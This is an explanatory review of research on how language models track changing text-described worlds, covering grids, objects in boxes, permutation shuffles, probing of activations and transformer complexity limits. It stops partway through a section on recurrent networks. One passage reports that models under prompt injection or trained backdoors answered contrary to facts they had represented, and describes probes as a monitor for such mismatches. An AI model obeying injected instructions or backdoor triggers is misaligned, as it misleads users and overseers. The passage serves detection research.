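# How faithfully language models track and rewrite a world state written as text

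## World states written as text, and how errors in them are counted

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Many of the tasks people give these models involve a small world that exists for the model only as text, such as a chessboard written as rows of letters, a table of stock, the rooms of a game, or a contract under revision. Keeping an accurate account of that world as it changes is called state tracking. Researchers mostly study it on toy worlds, because a program can work out the true state of a toy world at every moment and compare it with the model's version item by item.

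### States and transitions

A state is a complete description of a world at one moment, such as the value of every cell in a grid or the contents of every box. A transition is the change from one state to the next. If s(t) stands for the state at time t and a(t) for the action at that time, the rules of the world amount to a function F:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

The action may be a chess move, an instruction to pour one beaker into another, or a command that a player types into a game. Some worlds also change on their own. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) mentions a text adventure in which the tide rises and blocks the player's way, so the state has to include the time. If F is deterministic, the starting state and the list of actions determine every later state, and a simulator can produce the one right answer. Marking is harder when chance plays a part, because F then gives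 only probabilities.

A player of a text game usually sees only part of the state. Côté and colleagues point out that the game may reply "taken" whether the player picks up a blue key or a red apple, and that a chest's description may omit whether the chest is locked. A test that supplies the whole starting state and every action removes this difficulty, so the model only has to track how the state changes.

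That bookkeeping consists of three tasks. Reading a state means finding a fact in the current description, such as what is in box 3. Updating means applying F. Writing the state out means producing the whole new description, including everything that did not change. A model can do one of these well and another badly. For example, it may place a knight correctly on its new square but lose a pawn while copying the rest of the board. A question such as "where is the apple?" would not reveal this kind of mistake, because the model can answer in one word without copying the state.

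*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that predict in text how an environment will respond to an action, and sorts the states into prose, structured records and program code. Models produce prose easily, but prose does little to keep a state complete or consistent. A model can write the whole new state (a full rewrite) or only the changes (a state difference), which a program then applies to the old state.

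### Where a model can hold a state

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list using the lists for the tokens before it. The numbers at a given point in the network are called its activations.

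A model may hold a state only in its activations, without writing it out. To detect such a state, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a fact such as which piece stands on a square. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention, in which they change the activations, for example so that the probe predicts an empty square, and check whether the model's next move changes to match.

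A model can also write a state in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before its answer. If it writes down the state after each step, it can read that state back instead of working through all the steps in one pass through its layers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for the running total as words from the list came up, so the state was a single number. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason in writing, managed more than a hundred.

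The state can also be stored outside the model, in a file or a program. A program that stores a grid changes only the cells that a command names, so the other cells are not exposed to copying errors, though the model can still issue the wrong command. Li and colleagues describe systems in which the model writes F itself as code and the computer runs the transitions. Any mistake the model makes about the rules then goes into the code.

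### A grid, three moves and two mistakes

Four pieces, A to D, stand on a 3 by 3 grid. A move names a piece and a direction, and the piece slides that way until another piece or the edge stops it. The moves are A right, C up, then A down. The last grid below is a flawed answer that a model might return.

```
Start    A right  C up     A down   Flawed answer
A . .    . . A    C . A    C . .    C . .
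. B .    . B .    . B .    . B A    . . A
C . D    C . D    . . D    . . D    C . D
```

The order of the moves matters because C can reach the top row only after A has left the corner. The flawed answer shows C in its new place but also in its old one, at the bottom left. This is an update error, because a cell that should have changed did not. The answer also makes a preservation error by dropping B, which no move touched.

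Exact match is the share of answers in which every part of the state is right, so this answer scores zero. Cell accuracy is the share of cells that are right, here seven of nine. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a test on larger grids, uses both measures. Exact match gives the same score to an answer with one wrong cell as to an answer with a hundred. Cell accuracy can look better than it is, since at 99% a grid of 256 cells still contains two or three wrong ones on average. An unreadable answer fails exact match but has no cells to check, so Xu and colleagues average cell accuracy over readable answers only. A model that often gives unreadable answers can therefore still have high cell accuracy.

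The larger problem with cell accuracy is that most cells in a small world usually don't change. In the example, only three of the nine cells differ between the start and the true end state.

| Answer | Exact match | All cells | Changed cells | Unchanged cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer above | no | 7 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Copy of the starting grid | no | 6 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
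| Empty grid | no | 5 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| First move skipped, the others applied | no | 6 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

A program that ignores the moves and returns the starting grid gets 67% of the cells right. The flawed answer, which takes all three moves into account, gets only one more cell right. Copying the old state is therefore the baseline to beat, and it still scores fairly well over long histories. In Grid-Bench, it gets 63% of cells right after 16 events and 51% after 64, though it never produces a fully correct grid. Xu and colleagues also score changed and unchanged cells separately, which makes copying easy to detect.

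Even that split can misclassify an error. In the example, the top right cell is empty at the start, holds A for two moves, and is empty at the end, so a comparison of start and end counts it as unchanged. If a model left an A there, the split would count this as a preservation error, even though the model had failed to apply the last move.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose that a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets n steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself n times:

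P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, a model gets all twenty steps of a task right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so it fails nearly two-thirds of such tasks.

Solving the formula for n gives the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln s / ln p. The success rate falls to 50% after 13 or 14 steps when step accuracy p is 0.95, after 69 steps at 0.99 and after 693 at 0.999. Sinha and colleagues conclude that when step accuracy is already high, a gain that barely shows on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes. For illustration only, they assume that each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the whole task fail.

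The formula is a reasonable rough guide, though the fit is loose in places. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, had models rotate a 3 by 3 grid of digits, shift its middle row and swap its corners, for 5 to 50 steps. For the three strongest of five models, all of them now old, the best-fitting p was between 0.92 and 0.93, which implies about a 50% chance of a correct answer at eight to ten steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a fitted p of 0.929, the formula gives 48% accuracy at ten steps and 2.5% at fifty, but the model scored 25% and 10%. With forty trials, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall at ten steps, while the surplus at fifty comes from just four correct answers.

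One reason for a surplus is that errors can cancel or do no harm. In the worked example, suppose a model stops C one cell short, in the middle row. If a fourth move then sends C up again, the true C stays in the corner, the misplaced C moves into it, and the two grids agree. Chapra and colleagues checked the intermediate states that models wrote down and found that 14.5% of right answers, across the grid and two other tasks, came after a wrong intermediate state. They regard these as lucky guesses, which is plausible for their task about alliances, where the model only has to name one relationship. Luck is a poor explanation when the answer is nine different digits, which can be arranged in 362,880 ways. In that case, either a later error undid an earlier one or the final answer did not depend on the steps as written.

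The position of an error also matters. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that errors inserted near the end of a chain of thought damaged the final answer more than identical errors at the beginning. A formula that makes every error fatal ignores this difference. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to applying the same formula to single tokens, where a 1% error rate would leave a 100-token answer correct only 37% of the time. The paper proposes one error rate for a few key tokens on which the rest depend, and a much lower rate for the others. If ten of the 100 tokens carry the 1% risk and the rest carry none, the answer is correct 90% of the time. A rewritten grid may well be similar, with a few cells to work out and many to copy.

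The estimate can also fail in the opposite way, because one error can cause more. In the last row of the table, a model that skips the first move but applies the other two perfectly ends with three wrong cells. A still occupies the corner, so C stops beneath it and A then cannot move down. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if it follows from the model's own previous state, even if that state is wrong, and count the whole task as correct only if every step is correct.

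They also found a less mechanical way for earlier errors to lead to new ones. They put false earlier answers into the record of the running-total task at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free record, did worse after one with errors. The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned in writing before each answer, even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

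Chapra and colleagues infer from such linked errors that real accuracy must fall faster than pⁿ. This does not follow from their definition of p as the chance of a correct step from a correct state, because whatever happens after a run's first error cannot reduce the number of error-free runs. If p is instead the average accuracy over all steps, linked errors make the formula underestimate the share of error-free runs. For example, a hundred runs of twenty steps with an average accuracy of 95% contain a hundred wrong steps. If these are scattered at random, about 36 runs have no errors, but if they are bunched ten to a run, 90 have none. Linked errors make the failed runs more wrong, which cell accuracy measures and exact match does not. The share of error-free runs does fall faster than pⁿ if p itself declines as the text grows longer, and Sinha and colleagues saw such a decline in smaller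 models even when all earlier steps were correct.

### Where the tests came from

Checking answers against a simulated world was well established before today's models. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, built bAbI, twenty sets of questions from a simulation in which characters walk about and pick things up. The answers are a word or a short list, so bAbI tests reading and updating a state but not writing one out. To get more natural language, Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, generated sequences of states for beakers, people on a stage and tangram figures, and paid crowd workers to describe each change, which produced instructions as terse as "mix". Each example in this collection, which later papers call SCONE, has five instructions, and a system succeeds if it reaches the right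 final state. ProPara, from Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, uses no simulator. It contains 488 paragraphs that people wrote about real processes such as photosynthesis, each with a grid that records where every participant is after every sentence. Human annotators filled in the locations, and their average pairwise agreement was only 0.67, so the reference is less certain than a simulator's. One of the two models in that paper completed its grid by assuming that a thing stays where it was unless the text gives a reason to move it. TextWorld, from the same year, returned to simulation and made it interactive. It generates whole text games, and its engine keeps the complete state while the player sees only the current room and an inventory.

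## Objects moved between boxes

Entity tracking means following where things are, or what they are like, through a text that describes changes. Much of the research on it uses a world of seven boxes and a supply of everyday objects from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). They designed this world after concluding that an earlier experiment, on beakers, mostly gave models credit for cases that need no tracking.

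### Beakers, text games and a misleading score

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether a model's activations contain the state of the world that a text describes. They used two early transformers, BART and T5, with texts from TextWorld games and from Alchemy, the beaker part of SCONE. An Alchemy text lists what seven beakers hold and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. The researchers used a linear probe, which could read out a state but had little capacity to compute one. The probe took the activations at the words that first described a beaker and predicted what that beaker held after the instructions.

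With T5, the probe got 75.5% of individual beakers right and all seven right in 14.3% of cases. In TextWorld, it got 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects right, and 53.8% of complete states. Li, Nye and Andreas also ran T5 on two texts that had the same opening but described draining different beakers. They then copied the activations for the second text's drained beaker into the first run, which should make both beakers count as empty. Of the instructions T5 then generated, 75.4% were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the two unaltered runs.

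Kim and Schuster looked at which beakers the probe had got right. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker still held what it held at the start. In another 24.9%, it had become empty, often after an instruction to drain it, which reveals the final state whatever was there before. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases and 3.1% on the hard ones, which were the remaining 12.4%. The hard beakers it got right therefore make up about 0.4% of all beakers. With seven beakers to a state, fewer than 3% of states can contain one, so most of the 14.3% of states that the probe got completely right must have had no hard beakers.

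The other two results have similar weaknesses. In TextWorld, always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%. In the intervention, the copied beaker was always one that the text had just drained, so the word "drain" could account for the effect even if the model didn't track quantities. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports an Alchemy evaluation based on models' predictions instead of a probe, which contradicted the probing result. Models predicted states and modelled the text better when their training text explicitly described the state.

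### A world without easy cues

A boxes scenario begins with a list of what each box holds. Twelve operations follow, each putting a new object into a box, removing an object, or moving one to another box. The objects come from a list of 100 ordinary nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain", and a box holds three at most. The model must state the contents of every box before the first operation and after each one, which makes 91 questions per scenario. For instance, if the book starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 2, and the book then moves to Box 2, the model must complete "Box 2 contains" with the apple and the book, in either order. Each box is scored by exact match, so an answer counts only if it names every object in the box and no others.

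Several features of the design block shortcuts. A program places the objects at random, so knowing that eggs usually end up in bowls does not help. No operation empties a box outright, so no single phrase gives the answer the way "drain" did. Kim and Schuster also report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box, because a model can answer questions about an untouched box by copying its initial description. Their baseline is a program that guesses up to three of the objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

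The task also has two harder versions. In one, an instruction can move the contents of a box without listing them. In the other, a world may contain a big brain and a small brain, and a reader told to move "the brain" must know which one is currently in the box.

### Early results and the effect of code

The original GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the starting contents. GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline and still gave a box's full contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on it. But in the two harder versions, its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as operations accumulated. GPT-4 did much better on all versions, though its accuracy also fell with each further operation.

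Kim and Schuster suspected that the GPT-3.5 models outperformed the GPT-3 models because they had trained on much more code. Understanding a program requires keeping track of its variables, so code may teach tracking more directly than prose does. Human feedback could also have explained the gap, but one GPT-3.5 model had received none and still outperformed GPT-3. OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so the comparison could not establish that code was the cause.

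In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) repeated the test on pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a version trained further on code. The code model was clearly better in the DeepSeek pair and in the Llama 2 pairs with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The gains were small for Gemma and for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Further training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. The best model, an instruction-tuned CodeLlama with 70 billion parameters, was right about 64.9% of the boxes that at least one operation had touched. Scores for touched and untouched boxes need to be reported separately because they can differ widely. The original Llama 7B scored 98% on untouched boxes and 4% on the others. These pairs do not fully isolate the effect of code, because no model was given the same amount of extra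 training on ordinary text.

Models can also learn the skill from the boxes task itself, rather than from code. Kim and Schuster trained a small T5 on the task, and it became nearly perfect. When its training examples had at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of boxes right after longer sequences. A T5 trained on the task from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty, so the first model's success depended partly on its earlier training on general text.

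### When the contents of a box become readable

We can't tell from these scores how a model arrives at its answer. It might keep a running record of all seven boxes and update it at each operation, or it might work out a box's contents only when the question names that box. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these happens. The group, which includes Kim and Schuster, worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B. The text ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model had to continue immediately.

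They trained two kinds of probe on the activations at that final "the". A global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held a given object, or that none did. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer of CodeLlama-13B, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. A third kind of probe identified very accurately which objects the text had mentioned. The activations therefore carried some information about the whole text, but it was not organized by box.

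The gap is smaller than the two numbers suggest. Random guessing scores about 0.12 with eight possible answers and 0.5 with two. Each box also holds few of the objects in a text, so a local probe that always answered "absent" would score well. Tang and colleagues therefore give separate figures for the objects that are in the box. The local probes detected 63% of these, and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there. Similar probes at the box number in each operation, before the question, detected only 29%, and 13% of their reports were correct. This suggests that some of the information about a box becomes readable only at the question. A running record of all the boxes is therefore unlikely, but it isn't ruled out, because a linear probe can miss what a network stores in a more complicated form.

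Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model works through the operations in order, layer by layer, once it has the question. If it did, the contents of the box before the last operation should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. The probes they trained could read these earlier states in about the same layers as the final one, and less accurately. This is what one would expect if the probes were detecting only the overlap between the two states, which is large because one operation changes little. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did find layer-by-layer processing in models that they trained to combine permutations. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to proceed in order in the boxes task, because every operation names the objects it affects.

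The evidence thus suggests that the language model gathers the information it needs from all the operations in parallel, and only after it reaches the question. This agrees with work by Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), which Tang and colleagues cite as evidence that models tend to compute only what their goal requires. This method saves computation if the text ends with one question, but it doesn't produce a complete record that the model could use to answer a question about another box.

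### How the model finds an object

To answer, a model must connect each object with its box, which researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in texts about facts that don't change, such as which person lives in which country. They found that a model marks the two members of a pair with matching vectors (lists of numbers) called binding IDs. These vectors lie in a limited region of the activation space, the binding subspace, and the model has trouble telling apart pairs whose vectors are close together.

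Such marks partly reflect the order in which pairs appear. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found across nine models that position works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but is unreliable in the middle. Models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word paired with it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item.

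Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama-13B uses position in the boxes task. An attention head is a part of a layer that lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. They ran the model on a text and on a copy with different objects, then swapped in the output of single heads to see which ones affected the probability of the right object. They identified four groups of heads, which Prakash and colleagues (2024) had already described for boxes whose contents never change. Suppose that the text puts the peach in Box 1 and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The groups work in this order:

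1. At the box number in the opening description, group D reads the phrase about the peach and supplies its position in the order of objects.
2. At the box number in the question, group C looks back to the earlier mention of Box 1 and picks up that position.
3. At the final "the", group B looks at the box number in the question and passes the position on.
4. Also at the final "the", but in later layers, group A looks back to the object at that position and raises its probability.

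Group B passes group A an object's position, not its name. Tang and colleagues copied this signal from one text into another that listed different objects in a different order. The model then named the object at the copied position in the second text.

An operation that puts the watch into Box 1 creates a second binding. The model retrieves the watch much as it retrieves the peach, using some of the same heads in groups A and B but largely different ones in C and D. It doesn't reliably combine the two results. In texts with one such operation, the first object CodeLlama-13B named was correct 91% of the time, but its complete answer was correct only about 19% of the time. It tended to list either the original objects or the new ones, rarely both. The four groups therefore explain how the model finds one correct object better than they explain how it compiles a full list.

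### The remove tag

Removal is harder to study because a correct answer leaves the object out. Tang and colleagues compared a model's scores for possible next words with and without a removal in the text. In CodeLlama-13B, adding the removal raised the scores of most objects but raised the removed object's score less, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, though not as far, when the removal concerned a box that the question did not ask about. Most of the models they tested showed this wider effect, including some without special training on code.

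Tang and colleagues then looked for the signal that causes the drop. They trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs, with three possible answers: the object is in the box, the text has removed it from there, or it was never there. The probes recovered the answer at two places in the removal instruction, the object's name and the box number. To learn which one the model uses, they erased the information at each place in turn. The model listed the removed object again when they erased the information at the object's name, but not when they erased it at the box number.

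The researchers call this signal a remove tag. The tag that affects the answer marks only the object, so it means "hat removed" even when the instruction was to remove the hat from a particular box. The information at the box number is more specific, but the model does not use it, and that information becomes harder to read in operations later in the text.

A tag marking an object as removed is enough for the original test. Each object exists only once, and the program that writes the scenarios never removes an object from a box that does not contain it. Any object removed from a box is therefore gone from the world, and the box number adds no information. Kim and Schuster left this shortcut open, though they blocked many others.

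A text outside those limits might place a hat in Box 3, then give an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0, and end with the question of what is in Box 3.

Box 0 never held the hat, so removing the hat from Box 0 should have no effect, and the answer for Box 3 is still "hat". The opening sentence binds the hat to Box 3, where the attention heads can find it. But the removal also puts a tag on the hat that lowers its rank no matter which box the question is about, so the model is likely to leave the hat out or name something else. This is a preservation error, in the previous section's terms, because an instruction about one box has removed an object from the model's answer about another.

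### Three predicted failures

Tang and colleagues predicted failures in this situation and two others, and wrote 300 texts for each of the three. In the second, two boxes each hold a pill and only one pill is removed. In the third, a peach is removed and later put into another box. The table gives the share of answers in which the object was wrongly missing, and the share of those failures in which erasing the tag restored the object.

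| Situation | Missing, CodeLlama-13B | Missing, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, 13B | Restored, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that never held the object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Objects with the same name in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The predictions held in all three situations for the smaller model and in two for the larger one. The repair supports the explanation, because it would do little if the tag were not involved. It is less impressive as a remedy, because the researchers applied it only to answers that had already failed, and the table shows results only for the layer that worked best. For objects that return, the repair restored few answers in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model must also determine that the removal came before the return. The 50% figure for Llama-3.1-70B is based on only a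 handful of failures.

The 84% may not consist entirely of tracking errors, because an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0 implies that the hat was there. A reader could reasonably suspect a mistake in the opening list and conclude that the hat is gone. The texts with two pills don't have this ambiguity, so the rates of 56% and 27% are better evidence of a tracking error. Taking something out and putting it back is the most ordinary of the three situations, and the larger model almost always handled it correctly.

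CodeLlama dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and both had to answer without a chain of thought. On the standard task, with two worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-70B got 91% of boxes right after one operation on the box and 57% after seven. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought helps because it breaks a long history into short stretches, which give the signals less time to fade. They did not test this, so it is unclear whether newer models that reason in writing still rely on such a tag.

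### Stories and conversations

Models may do poorly on lists of boxes partly because such lists are an unusual kind of text. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (August 2026), Drożdż and Heilbron tested models and people on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. The simplest stories had one object in one place. The hardest stories given to people had three objects moving among three places, and models also read some with four of each.

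The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object was. They answered 75.3% of open questions and 79.3% of multiple-choice ones correctly. Accuracy fell as stories became more complex, from 87.2% to 65.0% on the open questions. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the decline does not seem to come from length alone.

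The models' equivalent of multiple choice was to give the correct ending a higher probability than an incorrect one. By this measure, the Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level accuracy from 410 million upward. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100% at every level of complexity. Instruction tuning raised scores on open questions by as much as 52 points but did not raise scores on the probability comparison. Some models could therefore track objects before they could reliably answer questions about them. This may partly explain why small models failed on the boxes task, which requires a written answer.

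The comparison with humans somewhat favors the models, because a transformer can look back at every word of a story while it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they had no trouble doing the box task themselves when they could reread it.

The high scores on stories are compatible with the mechanism Tang and colleagues describe. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object is rather than what a place contains. If a story states where someone last put the object, a model can find that sentence after reading the question. To list the contents of a box, it must collect everything put in and exclude whatever was taken out. The stories also contain only moves from place to place, so they do not test cases where a remove tag would mislead a model.

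More natural text does not always make tracking easier. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) tested models with yes-or-no questions about conversations, such as one about who left which fruit in the garage, and about versions with a word or two changed. For example, changing "he didn't" to "he did" puts oranges in the garage. A model passed only if it answered correctly for the original conversation and all its altered versions. On the hand-edited conversations, none of the ten models passed more than 49% of the time, although several answered about three-quarters of the individual questions correctly. All ten were small or old by current standards, and some questions depend on what a speaker implies as well as on where things are.

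### Decoding the whole story

In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (November 2026), Liu reported much better results from reading a model's activations. Liu worked out where every object was after each sentence of the bAbI stories about people and the things they carry, then used a decoder to recover these locations from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence. The decoder got 98.1% of the locations right, and it got every location right in 82.8% of the stories.

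This result is compatible with the finding that models keep no running record of the world, because the decoder can do all the tracking itself. It does much more than a simple probe. It predicts where each person is and who is holding each object, carries these estimates from one sentence to the next, and applies a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. Liu tested how much the decoder contributes by giving it only the input embeddings of each sentence, the numbers that represent the words before the network has processed them. Accuracy was 98.5%, no worse than before, so the decoder's success is no evidence that the language model does any tracking.

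The weaker decoders in the same experiment, which had no memory from one sentence to the next, got only 42% to 46% of locations right. Their results are more informative about the model, because their task should have been much easier if the model had an up-to-date record at the end of each sentence. Liu took activations from only one middle layer, so the record could be elsewhere, but the low scores fit what Tang and colleagues found with the boxes.

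### Propositional probes as a monitor

A method for reading what a model represents about its input would also help check the model's answers. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed one that turns the model's activations into simple statements. Given a text that describes Greg as a nurse and Laura as a physicist, it should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

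*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains the method using countries of residence as an example. One probe detects names in the activations and another detects countries. A binding probe then checks which names and countries have matching values in the binding subspace, and the method outputs each match as a statement. Li, Nye and Andreas had to propose a statement and use their probe to test whether it was true, whereas the newer method builds statements from the names and countries it detects.

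Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The researchers then tested three settings in which models gave answers that did not match the text: prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input; backdoors, which are responses that training has tied to a trigger; and cases in which gender stereotypes affect the answer. In all three, the statements from the probes still agreed with the text, so the models had apparently represented the facts correctly and then answered as if they were different. A monitor could compare the probes' statements with the model's answers and flag disagreements.

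The method can report only the kinds of facts and values that someone has chosen in advance and trained probes for. Feng and colleagues also worked with facts that stay the same throughout the text. When the state changes, the bindings in the activations may describe the opening arrangement, and the tests on CodeLlama-13B suggest that the model doesn't combine the later operations until it reaches a question about a particular box. A monitor that reads the activations earlier would have to apply those operations itself. Liu's control shows that it could then report the correct state even if the model had lost track of it.

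## Shuffled items: what a model can compute without writing the steps down

Instructions about boxes name the objects they affect, so a model can wait for the question and then collect the relevant instructions. This doesn't work for shuffling, because which items move when the model is told to swap positions 1 and 4 depends on the current order. Researchers use shuffles of five items as a standard test because the task involves almost nothing except tracking. There are only 120 possible orders, and the rules fit on one line. It is also the task for which theorists have the clearest limit on what a transformer can compute without a chain of thought.

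### Four swaps

```
Start                     A B C D E
Swap positions 1 and 2    B A C D E
Swap positions 2 and 3    B C A D E
Swap positions 4 and 5    B C A E D
Swap positions 1 and 4    E C A B D
```

The order of the swaps matters. If the second swap comes before the first, the items end up as C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

A rearrangement of positions is a permutation, and carrying out several in a row is called composing them. The first two swaps compose into one permutation, which sends the item in position 1 to position 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2. The last two compose into another, which sends the item in position 1 to position 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. Applying the two permutations in order to A B C D E gives E C A B D again. A model can therefore combine neighbouring steps before working out which items they move, as long as it keeps the combined steps in order.

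A model can't skip any step of a shuffle. Every permutation can be undone, so replacing a single step with a different one always changes the final order. In the boxes world, by contrast, removing an object for good makes its earlier moves irrelevant.

### The limit on a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, however long the text is. Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when each gate can take any number of inputs and compute, for example, whether most of them are true. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length. In the class NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem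 in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows no faster than logarithmically with the length of the text. Barrington (1989) showed that composing permutations of five items is complete for NC¹, which means every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. If one of these transformers could compose such permutations correctly at every length, all of NC¹ would therefore be inside TC⁰.

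Barrington's translation relies on the fact that the order of permutations can matter. Given two permutations, a and b, and two conditions, X and Y, it applies a if X holds, then b if Y holds, then undoes a if X holds, then undoes b if Y holds. If both conditions hold, some items move, provided that a and b give different results in different orders; otherwise the steps cancel and nothing moves. These four steps compute "X and Y". With five items, a and b can be chosen so that the result is a permutation of the same kind, which can then be used to build a larger formula. Each further level of gates multiplies the number of steps by four, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a shuffle of only n² steps. With four items or fewer, repeating the construction eventually produces only permutations that move nothing, and mathematicians call groups of permutations with this property solvable.

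The same limit applies to other tasks. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking five or more objects as they swap places in a video is at least as hard as the shuffle. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) translates the shuffle into a question about paths through a graph.

The argument depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which almost all theorists believe but nobody had proved as of early December 2026. The date matters because AI systems have been settling questions of this kind quickly. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), a complexity theorist's blog post of 25 November, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, but it reports no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of that company's October results,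 doesn't include one either. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), from November, still calls the separation a conjecture.

### Shortcuts through a shuffle

With three items, a network can avoid going through the steps in order. If A, B and C are at the corners of a triangle, every permutation is a rotation, a flip, or both, and a flip reverses the direction of every later rotation. The network can find the final order by adding up the rotations modulo 3, counting each as positive if an even number of flips came before it and negative if an odd number did. A circuit can do all this counting in parallel, so three-item shuffles are in TC⁰.

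*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) showed that a constant number of layers is enough whenever the permutations form a solvable group. For any other task with a finite number of states, including the five-item shuffle, a transformer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight steps take three rounds and n steps take about log₂ n, so the number of layers has to grow with the length of the shuffle, but slowly.

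A trained network does not necessarily find such a method. Liu and colleagues found that trained models' shortcuts worked at the lengths used in training but failed at longer ones. In experiments on five-item permutations, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different sequence lengths, so a model that can compose ten permutations may have learned little that helps it compose eleven.

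### Recurrent networks that can swap

A recurrent network carries a state of fixed size through the text and updates it at every token, which seems well suited to tracking a shuffle. Traditional recurrent networks can do this, but their updates are nonlinear, so training has to go through a text one token at a time. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba use simpler, linear updates that can be combined in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that this puts them in TC⁰ as well. In Mamba, an update multiplies each number in the state separately, and such multiplications give the same result in any order, whereas changing the order of swaps can change the result.

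Gated DeltaNet, a more recent linear design, can mix different parts of its state. At each token it computes

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

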